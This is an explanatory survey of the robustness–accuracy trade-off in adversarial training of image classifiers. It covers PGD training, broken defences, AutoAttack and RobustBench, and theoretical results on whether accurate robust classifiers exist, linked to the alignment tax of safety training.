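# The robustness–accuracy trade-off in adversarial training and what it implies for the cost of safety training

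## Adversarial training and how its cost in accuracy is measured

Adversarial training is meant to make a neural network harder to fool. The developer alters each training example, within fixed limits, in whatever way most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered version with the original label. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Classifiers trained this way withstand many attacks that leave an ordinary network with almost no correct answers, but they also tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about what causes this loss of accuracy and whether it is avoidable.

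The disagreement matters to people who work on language models because they also train systems to withstand hostile use and worry about the alignment tax, which is the capability or usefulness a model loses because its developers trained it to be aligned or safe. A classifier's lost accuracy is a similar but narrower loss and is easier to measure, although the field took several years to measure it properly.

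### Adversarial examples and the two accuracies

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, reported that they could make accurate networks fail on inputs that looked the same as ordinary ones. They found this hard to reconcile with the networks' good performance on new data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described how a small change to an example from the dataset, chosen to mislead the network as much as possible, makes the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

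To measure how well a network resists such inputs, researchers first have to specify what the attacker may do. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as deer, ship and truck. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the usual rule lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, a limit written as ε = 8/255. The attacker can change all the values in the picture at once, raising some and lowering others. The set of all permitted changes is called the perturbation set, written Δ. In the standard setting, the attacker also knows everything about the network, including its weights.

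The limit, ε, is a convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers choose ε so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the perturbation set. For example, a picture of a deer should still show a deer after every colour value is changed by 8. The paper adds that resisting these changes is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient, since real attackers don't have to respect the limit.

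A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. The attacker is also allowed to leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

Researchers can't test every permitted change to an image, and computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. They therefore run the strongest attack they have and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find more errors. A weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

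### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the network's output is, as small as possible over images x with labels y:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial training inserts an attacker into the same expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

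For each image, the inner maximum finds the permitted change δ that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred their approach on this min-max problem because a small loss for the worst permitted change guarantees a small loss for all of them. The second expression has no separate term for the unaltered image.

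The inner maximum is hard to compute. A fast approximation takes a single step, shifting every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at ε = 8/255 overfits to the narrow set of altered images that one step produces, and has no defence against attacks that take more steps. They instead used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps.

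1. For each image in the batch, pick a random starting point inside the perturbation set, so that every colour value begins somewhere within 8 of its original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. Keep only its sign, and move each colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original. This is the projection. Go back to step 2 until seven steps are complete.
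4. Treat the result as the training image, keep the original label, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update them as in ordinary training.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and α for the step size, each attack step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Suppose a colour value is 100 in the photograph and the random start puts it at 103. If increasing the value raises the loss, the next three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108, the highest value allowed. It stays there unless the sign of its gradient flips as the rest of the picture changes.

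To test whether seven steps of this attack come close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many different end points with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better, but it isn't evidence about other kinds of attack. The support for the weight update is also empirical. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst point is a valid descent direction for the min-max problem, but it assumes smooth functions and an exact maximum, and neither holds here. They relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell during training.

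Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so training with seven attack steps needs eight such rounds per update instead of the one that ordinary training needs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold, but point to newer algorithms that avoid most of it.

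### The loss as first measured

Everyone expected adversarial training to require more compute. It was less obvious that it would reduce accuracy, since early results suggested the opposite. Goodfellow and colleagues had lowered a network's error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by including their one-step adversarial examples in its training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) challenges the popular view that adversarial training is the ultimate form of data augmentation, like padding a training set with cropped or flipped copies, and so should only help.

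On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy. Mądry and colleagues used a wide residual network, a large and standard design at the time, which reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a similar network and found a larger drop in standard accuracy, from 95.29% to 85.49%. They also attacked Mądry's model with slightly different settings and measured 47.04% robust accuracy. These first estimates put the loss in standard accuracy at eight to ten percentage points, meaning that errors rose from about 5 in 100 ordinary images to 13 or 15. Robust accuracy rose from roughly zero to nearly 50%.

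The loss of accuracy varied considerably with the setting. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues saw standard accuracy fall only from 99.2% to 98.8%, with an attacker who could shift each pixel by 30% of the range from black to white. Very small networks lost the most. When trained against a PGD attacker, they assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate. Tsipras and colleagues found that standard accuracy fell further as they enlarged ε, and that mixing unaltered images into the training batches did not prevent this. With only a few training images, however, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The eight-point drop therefore applies to one dataset, one perturbation set and one kind of network, and should not be assumed to hold for others.

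### Why weak attacks make robustness look free

Meanwhile, other groups were publishing defences that seemed to reduce accuracy much less. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence disrupts the gradient that PGD follows to find adversarial examples, but does not remove the examples themselves.

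Developers had done this in several ways, not always on purpose. One defence, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a string of ones and zeros, an operation with no useful gradient. Another randomly switched off parts of the network, so a gradient computed on one run was unreliable on the next. PixelDefend used a second, generative network to clean up the image before classification. This made the computation so deep that the gradient shrank as it was propagated back.

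Attackers can get around each of these tricks. If an operation has no gradient, the attacker runs it as usual on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced six of the seven defences, taken alone, to between 0 and 9% accuracy, and broke the seventh in part. PixelDefend's developers had claimed 46% robust accuracy with an ordinary classifier, about what Mądry and colleagues had achieved by giving up eight points of standard accuracy. When Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier that had 95% standard accuracy, its robust accuracy was 9%. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, well below adversarial training without the encoding. The two defences whose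 claims held up were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them had claimed only 16%, against an attacker restricted to half the usual perturbation size.

PGD can also overestimate a network's robustness when nobody has deliberately hidden the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced these failures to the fixed step size, which can leave the attack stuck if chosen poorly, and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a thousand can therefore make the attack fail without changing a single classification.

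AutoAttack is a fixed group of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, then halve the step size and resume from the best point found when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between class scores, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the network's output scores, without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. One network with 81.30% standard accuracy still classified 79.67% of images correctly under the cross-entropy version alone, but only 40.22% under the full group.

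Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one, by more than ten points for 13 of them. Mądry's model dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, six had standard accuracy above 90%. Their reported robust accuracies were as high as 68.7%, but under AutoAttack none exceeded 37% and two fell to practically zero. Among the 19 models with lower standard accuracy, 16 lost less than six points. The large overestimates were thus mostly for models that appeared to have escaped the trade-off, and anyone who had plotted the reported figures would have concluded that a model could become robust with little loss of standard accuracy.

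RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or contain an optimisation loop, because no standard test for them is reliable. Croce and colleagues concede that this may bias the list. They rerun every evaluation themselves where they have the model. The software flags a result if Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks, which should not happen when the gradients are informative. One model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and was flagged. Its score dropped to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack from more starting points.

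Outsiders can submit their own attacks to RobustBench, and a separate column records each model's lowest accuracy under any attack. This column still affects the ranking. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the second-place model has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that model, which puts it behind the leader's 73.71%.

Robust accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy a model has lost on clean images. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with an undefended network, which the leaderboard does not provide. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed at ε = 8/255. On average, their accuracy on clean images is 12.0 points below that of the best undefended classifier on record, but only 7.6 points below that of an undefended network with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset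 with a hundred classes, the gaps are 29.5 and 17.5 points.

The matched figure is the better guide to how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, since the other figure also includes the effect of old architectures. It is still rough, because about half the models across all of Bunzel's benchmarks had no exact match and were compared with a related network instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. The matching also ignores training data, so the accuracy loss may look smaller than it was when the robust network had extra images. The cleanest comparison remains the one Mądry and Zhang made, with the same network trained twice on the same images.

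### Four candidate causes

At least four causes could explain a loss of eight or ten points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. They can operate together, but they call for different remedies, and one of them can't be remedied.

1. A conflict in the data. Some patterns predict the label on ordinary images, yet an attacker can reverse them within the perturbation set. A classifier that uses them is accurate and fragile, and one that ignores them gives up accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can score high on both counts, however much data it has. If photographs resemble that task, the trade-off is inherent.
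2. Too little data. Getting a whole neighbourhood of images right may take more examples than getting one image right. Croce and colleagues observed that extra training data eased the trade-off among the models on their leaderboard, although every highly robust one still lost noticeable accuracy.
3. The training objective. The min-max loss counts only the worst version of each image. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives accuracy on the unaltered image a term of its own, with an adjustable weight between the two goals, so part of the loss may reflect how developers set up the training.
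4. A target that demands too much. Adversarial training insists on the original label everywhere in the perturbation set, which is reasonable only while the true label really does stay the same. Where a permitted change would turn one thing into another, or make the picture ambiguous, the developer is training the network to give a wrong or overconfident answer.

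## Whether any classifier can be both accurate and robust

A conflict in the data is the only one of the four candidate causes that developers could never remove by training. The argument over whether such a conflict exists has been mostly mathematical, and it starts from an artificial task on which every classifier has to give up some accuracy or some robustness.

### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

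In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature is strong because it equals the label most of the time. The other d features are weak. Each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 whose centre is shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

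With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. But the sign of the average of all 10,000 weak features gives the right label 99.87% of the time. Averaging keeps the mean at 0.03 on the label's side and shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero.

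Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to ε = 0.06. For an example of class +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves the centre of their average from +0.03 to −0.03. The averaging classifier is now right only when the average falls more than three standard deviations above its centre, which happens 0.13% of the time. The same shift can reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature still scores 95%.

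Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. The most accurate classifier possible on unaltered examples gives the strong feature a small weight alongside the average, and it is nearly as fragile as the average alone.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best combination for standard accuracy | about 99.95% | about 0.6% |
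| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The attacker's shift of 0.06 is tiny beside a strong feature of size 1. With a million weak features, a lean of 0.003 in each would give the same 99.87% accuracy, and shifts of 0.006 would reverse that lean. As inputs contain more numbers, a classifier can be accurate by adding up fainter patterns, and smaller changes are enough to reverse them.

### Why no cleverer classifier escapes

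Tsipras and colleagues proved that no rule, including any that a deep network might find, can beat all three classifiers. The proof is needed because three examples can't rule out a better classifier.

Take any classifier. Let a be its error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong, each averaged over the two classes. Since the strong feature is right with probability p, the overall standard error is pa + (1−p)b. Suppose the classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ. Then

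$$pa+(1-p)b\;\le\;\delta .$$

An attacker with ε ≥ 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η against the label. The weak features of class +1 then have exactly the distribution that class −1 normally has, and vice versa, while the strong feature stays the same.

After the attack, a +1 example whose strong feature is right has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. The same combination occurs without any attack in −1 examples whose strong feature is wrong. Predicting +1 for those examples is an error included in b, but under attack it is the correct prediction. So the classifier's accuracy on attacked examples whose strong feature is right is b, and by the same reasoning its accuracy on the remaining attacked examples is a. Its total accuracy under this attack is pb + (1−p)a, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than that, since a different attack might do more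 damage.

What remains is algebra. The term pb equals p/(1−p) times (1−p)b. The term (1−p)a is at most p/(1−p) times pa, provided that p is at least one half. Therefore

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;pb+(1-p)a\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big(pa+(1-p)b\big)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1−p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature. Above 95%, each additional percentage point of standard accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

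The proof holds however the classifier was obtained, even if it was trained on infinite data or written directly from the formulas above. Enough examples eliminate the loss in some other artificial tasks, but not in this one. With ordinary training, more examples would only bring the classifier closer to the accurate but fragile rule.

Tsipras and colleagues also analysed adversarial training on this task, for a linear classifier and a slightly larger lean (η of at least 4/√d). Ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features a weight of exactly zero, because after the attacker's shift a weak feature points, on average, to the wrong class, so any reliance on it adds to the loss. The resulting classifier has standard and robust accuracy of p. It loses standard accuracy because the weak features were useful,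 not because the training failed.

The result depends on the size of ε. If the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be centred two standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The averaging classifier would then keep about 97.7% accuracy under attack, and would be more accurate than the strong feature both with and without an attack. Accuracy and robustness conflict only when the attacker can reverse the patterns that provide the extra accuracy and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. At p = 1, a classifier could use the strong feature alone and be perfect.

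### Stripes and bell curves

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the input determines the label with certainty, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no standard errors, but every input lies within 0.1 of a stripe of the other class, so the attacker can always push it across, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and this 50% is the lowest robust error possible.

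This example stretches the idea of an attack, because moving an input from 0.25 to 0.31 changes its correct label. The striped classifier gives the new label, but that counts as a mistake because robust error is measured against the original label. Researchers who choose ε for photographs try to avoid this situation. The stripes prove that robustness and accuracy can conflict without any noise, but it is doubtful whether anyone should want the robust classifier in such a case.

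The conflict can be much milder when the data follow bell curves. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues derived the best classifiers exactly for two classes whose examples scatter evenly around the centres +μ and −μ. Their attacker may move an input by a straight-line distance of at most ε (the ℓ2 rule). In the weak-feature task, and in most work on photographs, the attacker may instead shift every number in the input by up to ε at once (the ℓ∞ rule).

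If the two classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier and the most robust classifier both put a flat boundary halfway between the centres. The attacker still causes extra errors, but giving up standard accuracy would not make the classifier more robust, so there is no trade-off.

If one class is rarer, the two boundaries differ. Write π for the share of class +1 and q for ln((1−π)/π). The best standard classifier answers +1 when x·μ exceeds q/2. The best robust classifier answers +1 when

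$$x\cdot\mu\,\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\Big)\;>\;\frac{q}{2}.$$

In effect, the attacker moves each class centre towards the other by ε. This makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the best robust classifier relies more on which class is common, and its boundary moves towards the rare class. In the example that Dobriban and colleagues plot, the rare class has 20% of the examples, the centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, and ε is 0.5. By their formulas, the best standard classifier has 88.8% standard accuracy and 79.2% robust accuracy, while the best robust classifier has 86.3% and 81.4%. Always guessing the common class would score 80% on both.

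That conflict is small, but it is as permanent as the one in the weak-feature task. The proof relies on the fact that, among all regions containing a given share of a bell curve's probability, those with a flat boundary gain the least probability when the attacker extends them by ε in every direction. So for any classifier, including a deep network with a more complicated boundary, there is one with a flat boundary that does at least as well on both accuracy and robustness.

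Dobriban and colleagues give an example with a third class between the other two, where the middle class has 30% of the examples and each outer class has 35%. In this example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the most accurate classifier. An attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can push any input out of a middle region narrower than 2ε, so a region that narrow doesn't help under attack. A slight change in the class shares can therefore make the best robust classifier switch from never predicting the middle class to giving it a wide region.

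The reassuring result for equally common classes doesn't carry over to an attacker who may shift every feature. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) contains a formula for this case, along with a proof that no non-linear classifier can do better than the best linear one. For equally common classes, features with standard deviation 1 and a classifier that weights the features by w, the formula in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) reduces to

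$$\text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-w\cdot\mu}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every feature the classifier uses adds to that sum, so ten thousand small weights give the attacker a great deal to work with.

Suppose one feature leans by 1.645, ten thousand others lean by 0.03, and ε is again 0.06. The best standard classifier uses all of them and has 99.97% standard accuracy but only about 3% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 94.3% robust accuracy. For this kind of attacker, Dobriban and colleagues report that the best robust linear classifier lowers every lean by ε and ignores features whose lean is no more than ε. Whether accuracy and robustness conflict can thus depend on the shape of the perturbation set, even when the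 classes stay the same.

### The case that photographs are different

All of these tasks are artificial, and none of the proofs involves real photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that standard image datasets avoid the conflict because they are r-separated, meaning that any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. If an attacker can move an image by less than r, no altered image of one class can coincide with an altered image of another, so a boundary can separate them.

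They measured this directly by finding the nearest training image of a different class for every training and test image. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which matches the attacker's rule.

| Dataset | Closest pair of different classes, one in the test set | Closest pair of different classes, both in the training set | Usual ε |
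|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value, while the attacker may change each value by up to 8. After Yang and colleagues excluded a few faulty examples, differently labelled images in all four datasets were more than twice the attacker's limit apart. In SVHN, they excluded three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate that appeared under two labels.

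Separation of this kind guarantees that a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy exists. Suppose each class is a known set of images and the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves the image by less than r, then by the triangle inequality it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

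Yang and colleagues restate this in a form that also applies to neural networks, which produce a score for each class. They divide the distances by r and treat the results as scores, with the lowest score winning. Moving the input by r can then change any score by at most 1. A function whose output changes at a limited rate near a given point is called locally Lipschitz there. The correct class's score starts at least 2 below every other score, so even if it rises by 1 and another falls by 1, the other can't drop below it. Any network whose scores change slowly and give the correct class a large enough lead is robust for the same reason. They also built proof-of-concept networks with high accuracy of both kinds on some of the datasets.

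They concluded from this that the trade-off on image tasks isn't intrinsic and results from current training methods. They point out that the weak-feature task doesn't contradict this conclusion, because its classes aren't separated. The weak features follow bell curves, which extend indefinitely, so each class can in principle produce any combination of them, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

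### Separation in a sample

The theorem is correct, but it applies to every image a class could contain, whereas the measurements cover only the images that were collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution unless one assumes the datasets are representative of it.

That is a very large assumption, as the weak-feature task shows. No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on that task, yet a sample from it would almost certainly pass the separation test. In a sample of 50,000 examples, with ten thousand weak features and ε = 0.06 as before, two examples from different classes differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The largest of these ten thousand differences is almost certain to exceed 4, even for the closest of the several hundred million pairs.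 The closest pair would therefore be more than 60 times ε apart, compared with about 7 times ε on CIFAR-10.

The test fails here because the attacker doesn't have to turn one collected example into another. The attacker only has to move an example to a point that the other class could just as easily have produced. When each input has thousands of numbers, almost all such points are missing from any dataset anyone could collect. This also weakens another of Yang and colleagues' objections, that the impossibility theorem needs an ε of at least 2η while the ε used on photographs is far smaller than the separation. The theorem's threshold depends on the lean of a single feature's average, while the separation is the largest difference between two whole images. In the weak-feature task, the corresponding distances are 0.03 and more than 4.

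Yang and colleagues suggest that even if some images of different classes do lie close together, such images must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, and so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible. This is true for a fixed test set, but it is also true for the weak-feature task, because somebody who already knew the test labels could draw a protected region around every test example. A developer needs a classifier that is also right about images nobody has labelled.

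Human vision may be better evidence that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, observe that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate. They use this against Fawzi and colleagues, who had modelled images as the output of a smooth generator and shown that no classifier of such images could be robust. If people are robust, the generator must be less smooth than that result requires. Tsipras and colleagues answered the human example by noting that people score lower than networks on certain benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, people are subject to the same trade-off, with more robustness and less accuracy. Neither side measured how accurate a person could be on CIFAR-10 under attack, and a low error rate doesn't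 show that a robust classifier can gain the last few percentage points of accuracy that are in dispute.

So the proofs on the two sides are compatible. Tsipras, Zhang and Dobriban and their colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict on some tasks however the classifier is trained, but not that CIFAR-10 is one of those tasks. Yang and colleagues proved that there is no conflict when classes are fully separated, but their measurements can't confirm that CIFAR-10's classes are. Their view is somewhat plausible because changing each colour value by 8 steps rarely makes a deer look like a ship, though this is weaker support for pictures that were already hard to tell apart. Even if Yang and colleagues are entirely right, present-day networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns, as Tsipras and colleagues also claimed, and will lose that part when adversarial training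 stops them from using those patterns.

### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can find it

Another weakness of the distance-to-class classifier is that a developer would need to know every image that belongs to each class to use it, and a developer who knew that would not need machine learning. The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but not that an algorithm could find it from examples in a reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues showed that in some cases no algorithm can.

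"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. The paper then constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists and can be found without too much data, but finding it takes too much computation.

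Each example in their task is a point in d dimensions, and the classes differ along a few hidden directions. Along each of these directions, the values of one class cluster around certain points, and the values of the other cluster around points in between. Bubeck and colleagues chose the clusters so that each class has the same mean, variance and higher moments as random noise, up to a high order. Both classes therefore look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the hidden directions, though someone who does can separate them almost perfectly, with a wide gap between them.

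They then added one more coordinate, equal to 0 for one class and to a small number ρ for the other. This makes the task trivial for ordinary training, because a linear classifier can get the label from that coordinate alone. But an attacker with ε greater than ρ can erase the difference, so a robust classifier has to find the hidden directions.

About as many examples as there are dimensions would be enough to identify the right directions if one could test every candidate against them, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the dimension. To show that no shortcut exists, Bubeck and colleagues considered algorithms that learn from averages. Such an algorithm may choose any function of an example and its label, and it receives the function's average value to within a small error. Most standard methods fit this description, including the gradient-based training of neural networks.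 Any such algorithm needs an exponential number of averages to do even slightly better than chance under attack. In practice, then, a developer faces a choice between accuracy and robustness as harsh as the one in the weak-feature task, even though a classifier with both exists.

Some methods, such as nearest-neighbour search, don't work from averages. Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was hard for those methods too but couldn't prove it. Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues replaced the restriction to methods that use averages with a standard cryptographic assumption in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). Their new task has a robust classifier that tolerates changes as large as the examples, but learning such a classifier is intractable if the assumption holds.

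This is only a possibility for photographs. Bubeck and colleagues call the extension to natural data the most important open question for their thesis, and a particularly difficult one, because researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images would be. A task whose robust pattern is as well hidden as a message in cipher may have little in common with telling deer from ships. But the construction does show that separation alone can't settle the practical question, because the hidden-direction classes are almost completely separated.

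Network size may be a further obstacle. Li, Jin and Zhong (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied ReLU networks on two-class problems with well-separated data. A moderately large network can classify the training examples correctly under attack, but doing the same for new examples can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If k numbers are enough to describe how the inputs vary, a size exponential in k suffices, and k may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

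The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 show the same gap between training and test examples. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of the unaltered training images but only 83.5% of the unaltered test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. The network therefore came close to the accurate and robust classifier described in the separation theorem on the training images, but not on images it hadn't seen. This could happen if a network is too small for the general rule, or if it is large enough but has seen too few examples.

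## What robust networks stop relying on, and what they gain

In the weak-feature task, adversarial training lowers accuracy because the classifier stops using patterns that are useful but that an attacker can reverse. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks trained on photographs lose accuracy for the same reason. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by editing the training images rather than the training method.

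They call any function that turns an image into a number a feature, for example a score for how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the feature f is scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

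A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. The weak features in the artificial task are non-robust in this sense.

### Images stripped of fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. If ordinary training on the remaining features produced a robust network, the fragility of ordinary networks would have to come at least partly from the images.

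1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image network, adversarially on CIFAR-10. Treat the activations in its last layer before the output as the list of robust features.
2. For each training image, say a ship, pick another training image at random, whatever its class. Adjust the pixels of this second image over 1,000 steps until the robust network's activations nearly match the ones it produces for the ship.
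3. Label the result "ship". Patterns that the robust network ignores still come mostly from the random image, so they should not predict the label.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The control was another set built with an ordinary network in step 1. The attacker in these tests could move an image by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that changes each colour value by about 2.3 on a 0-to-255 scale.

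| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without attacks, yet it classified nearly half the test images correctly under attack at ε = 0.25. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

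The table is less informative about lost accuracy. The network trained on robust features lost almost ten points of standard accuracy compared with the ordinary one, but the control network lost 7.6 points without becoming robust. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from editing the images, and the networks trained on the two edited sets differ by only about two points.

The robustness was also fairly weak. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an attacker who could shift every colour value. Their network had 42.2% robust accuracy at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. (The attack aimed at one chosen wrong class, which makes it easier to resist than an attack that accepts any error.) According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*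 (2023) took a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone can't make a network robust.

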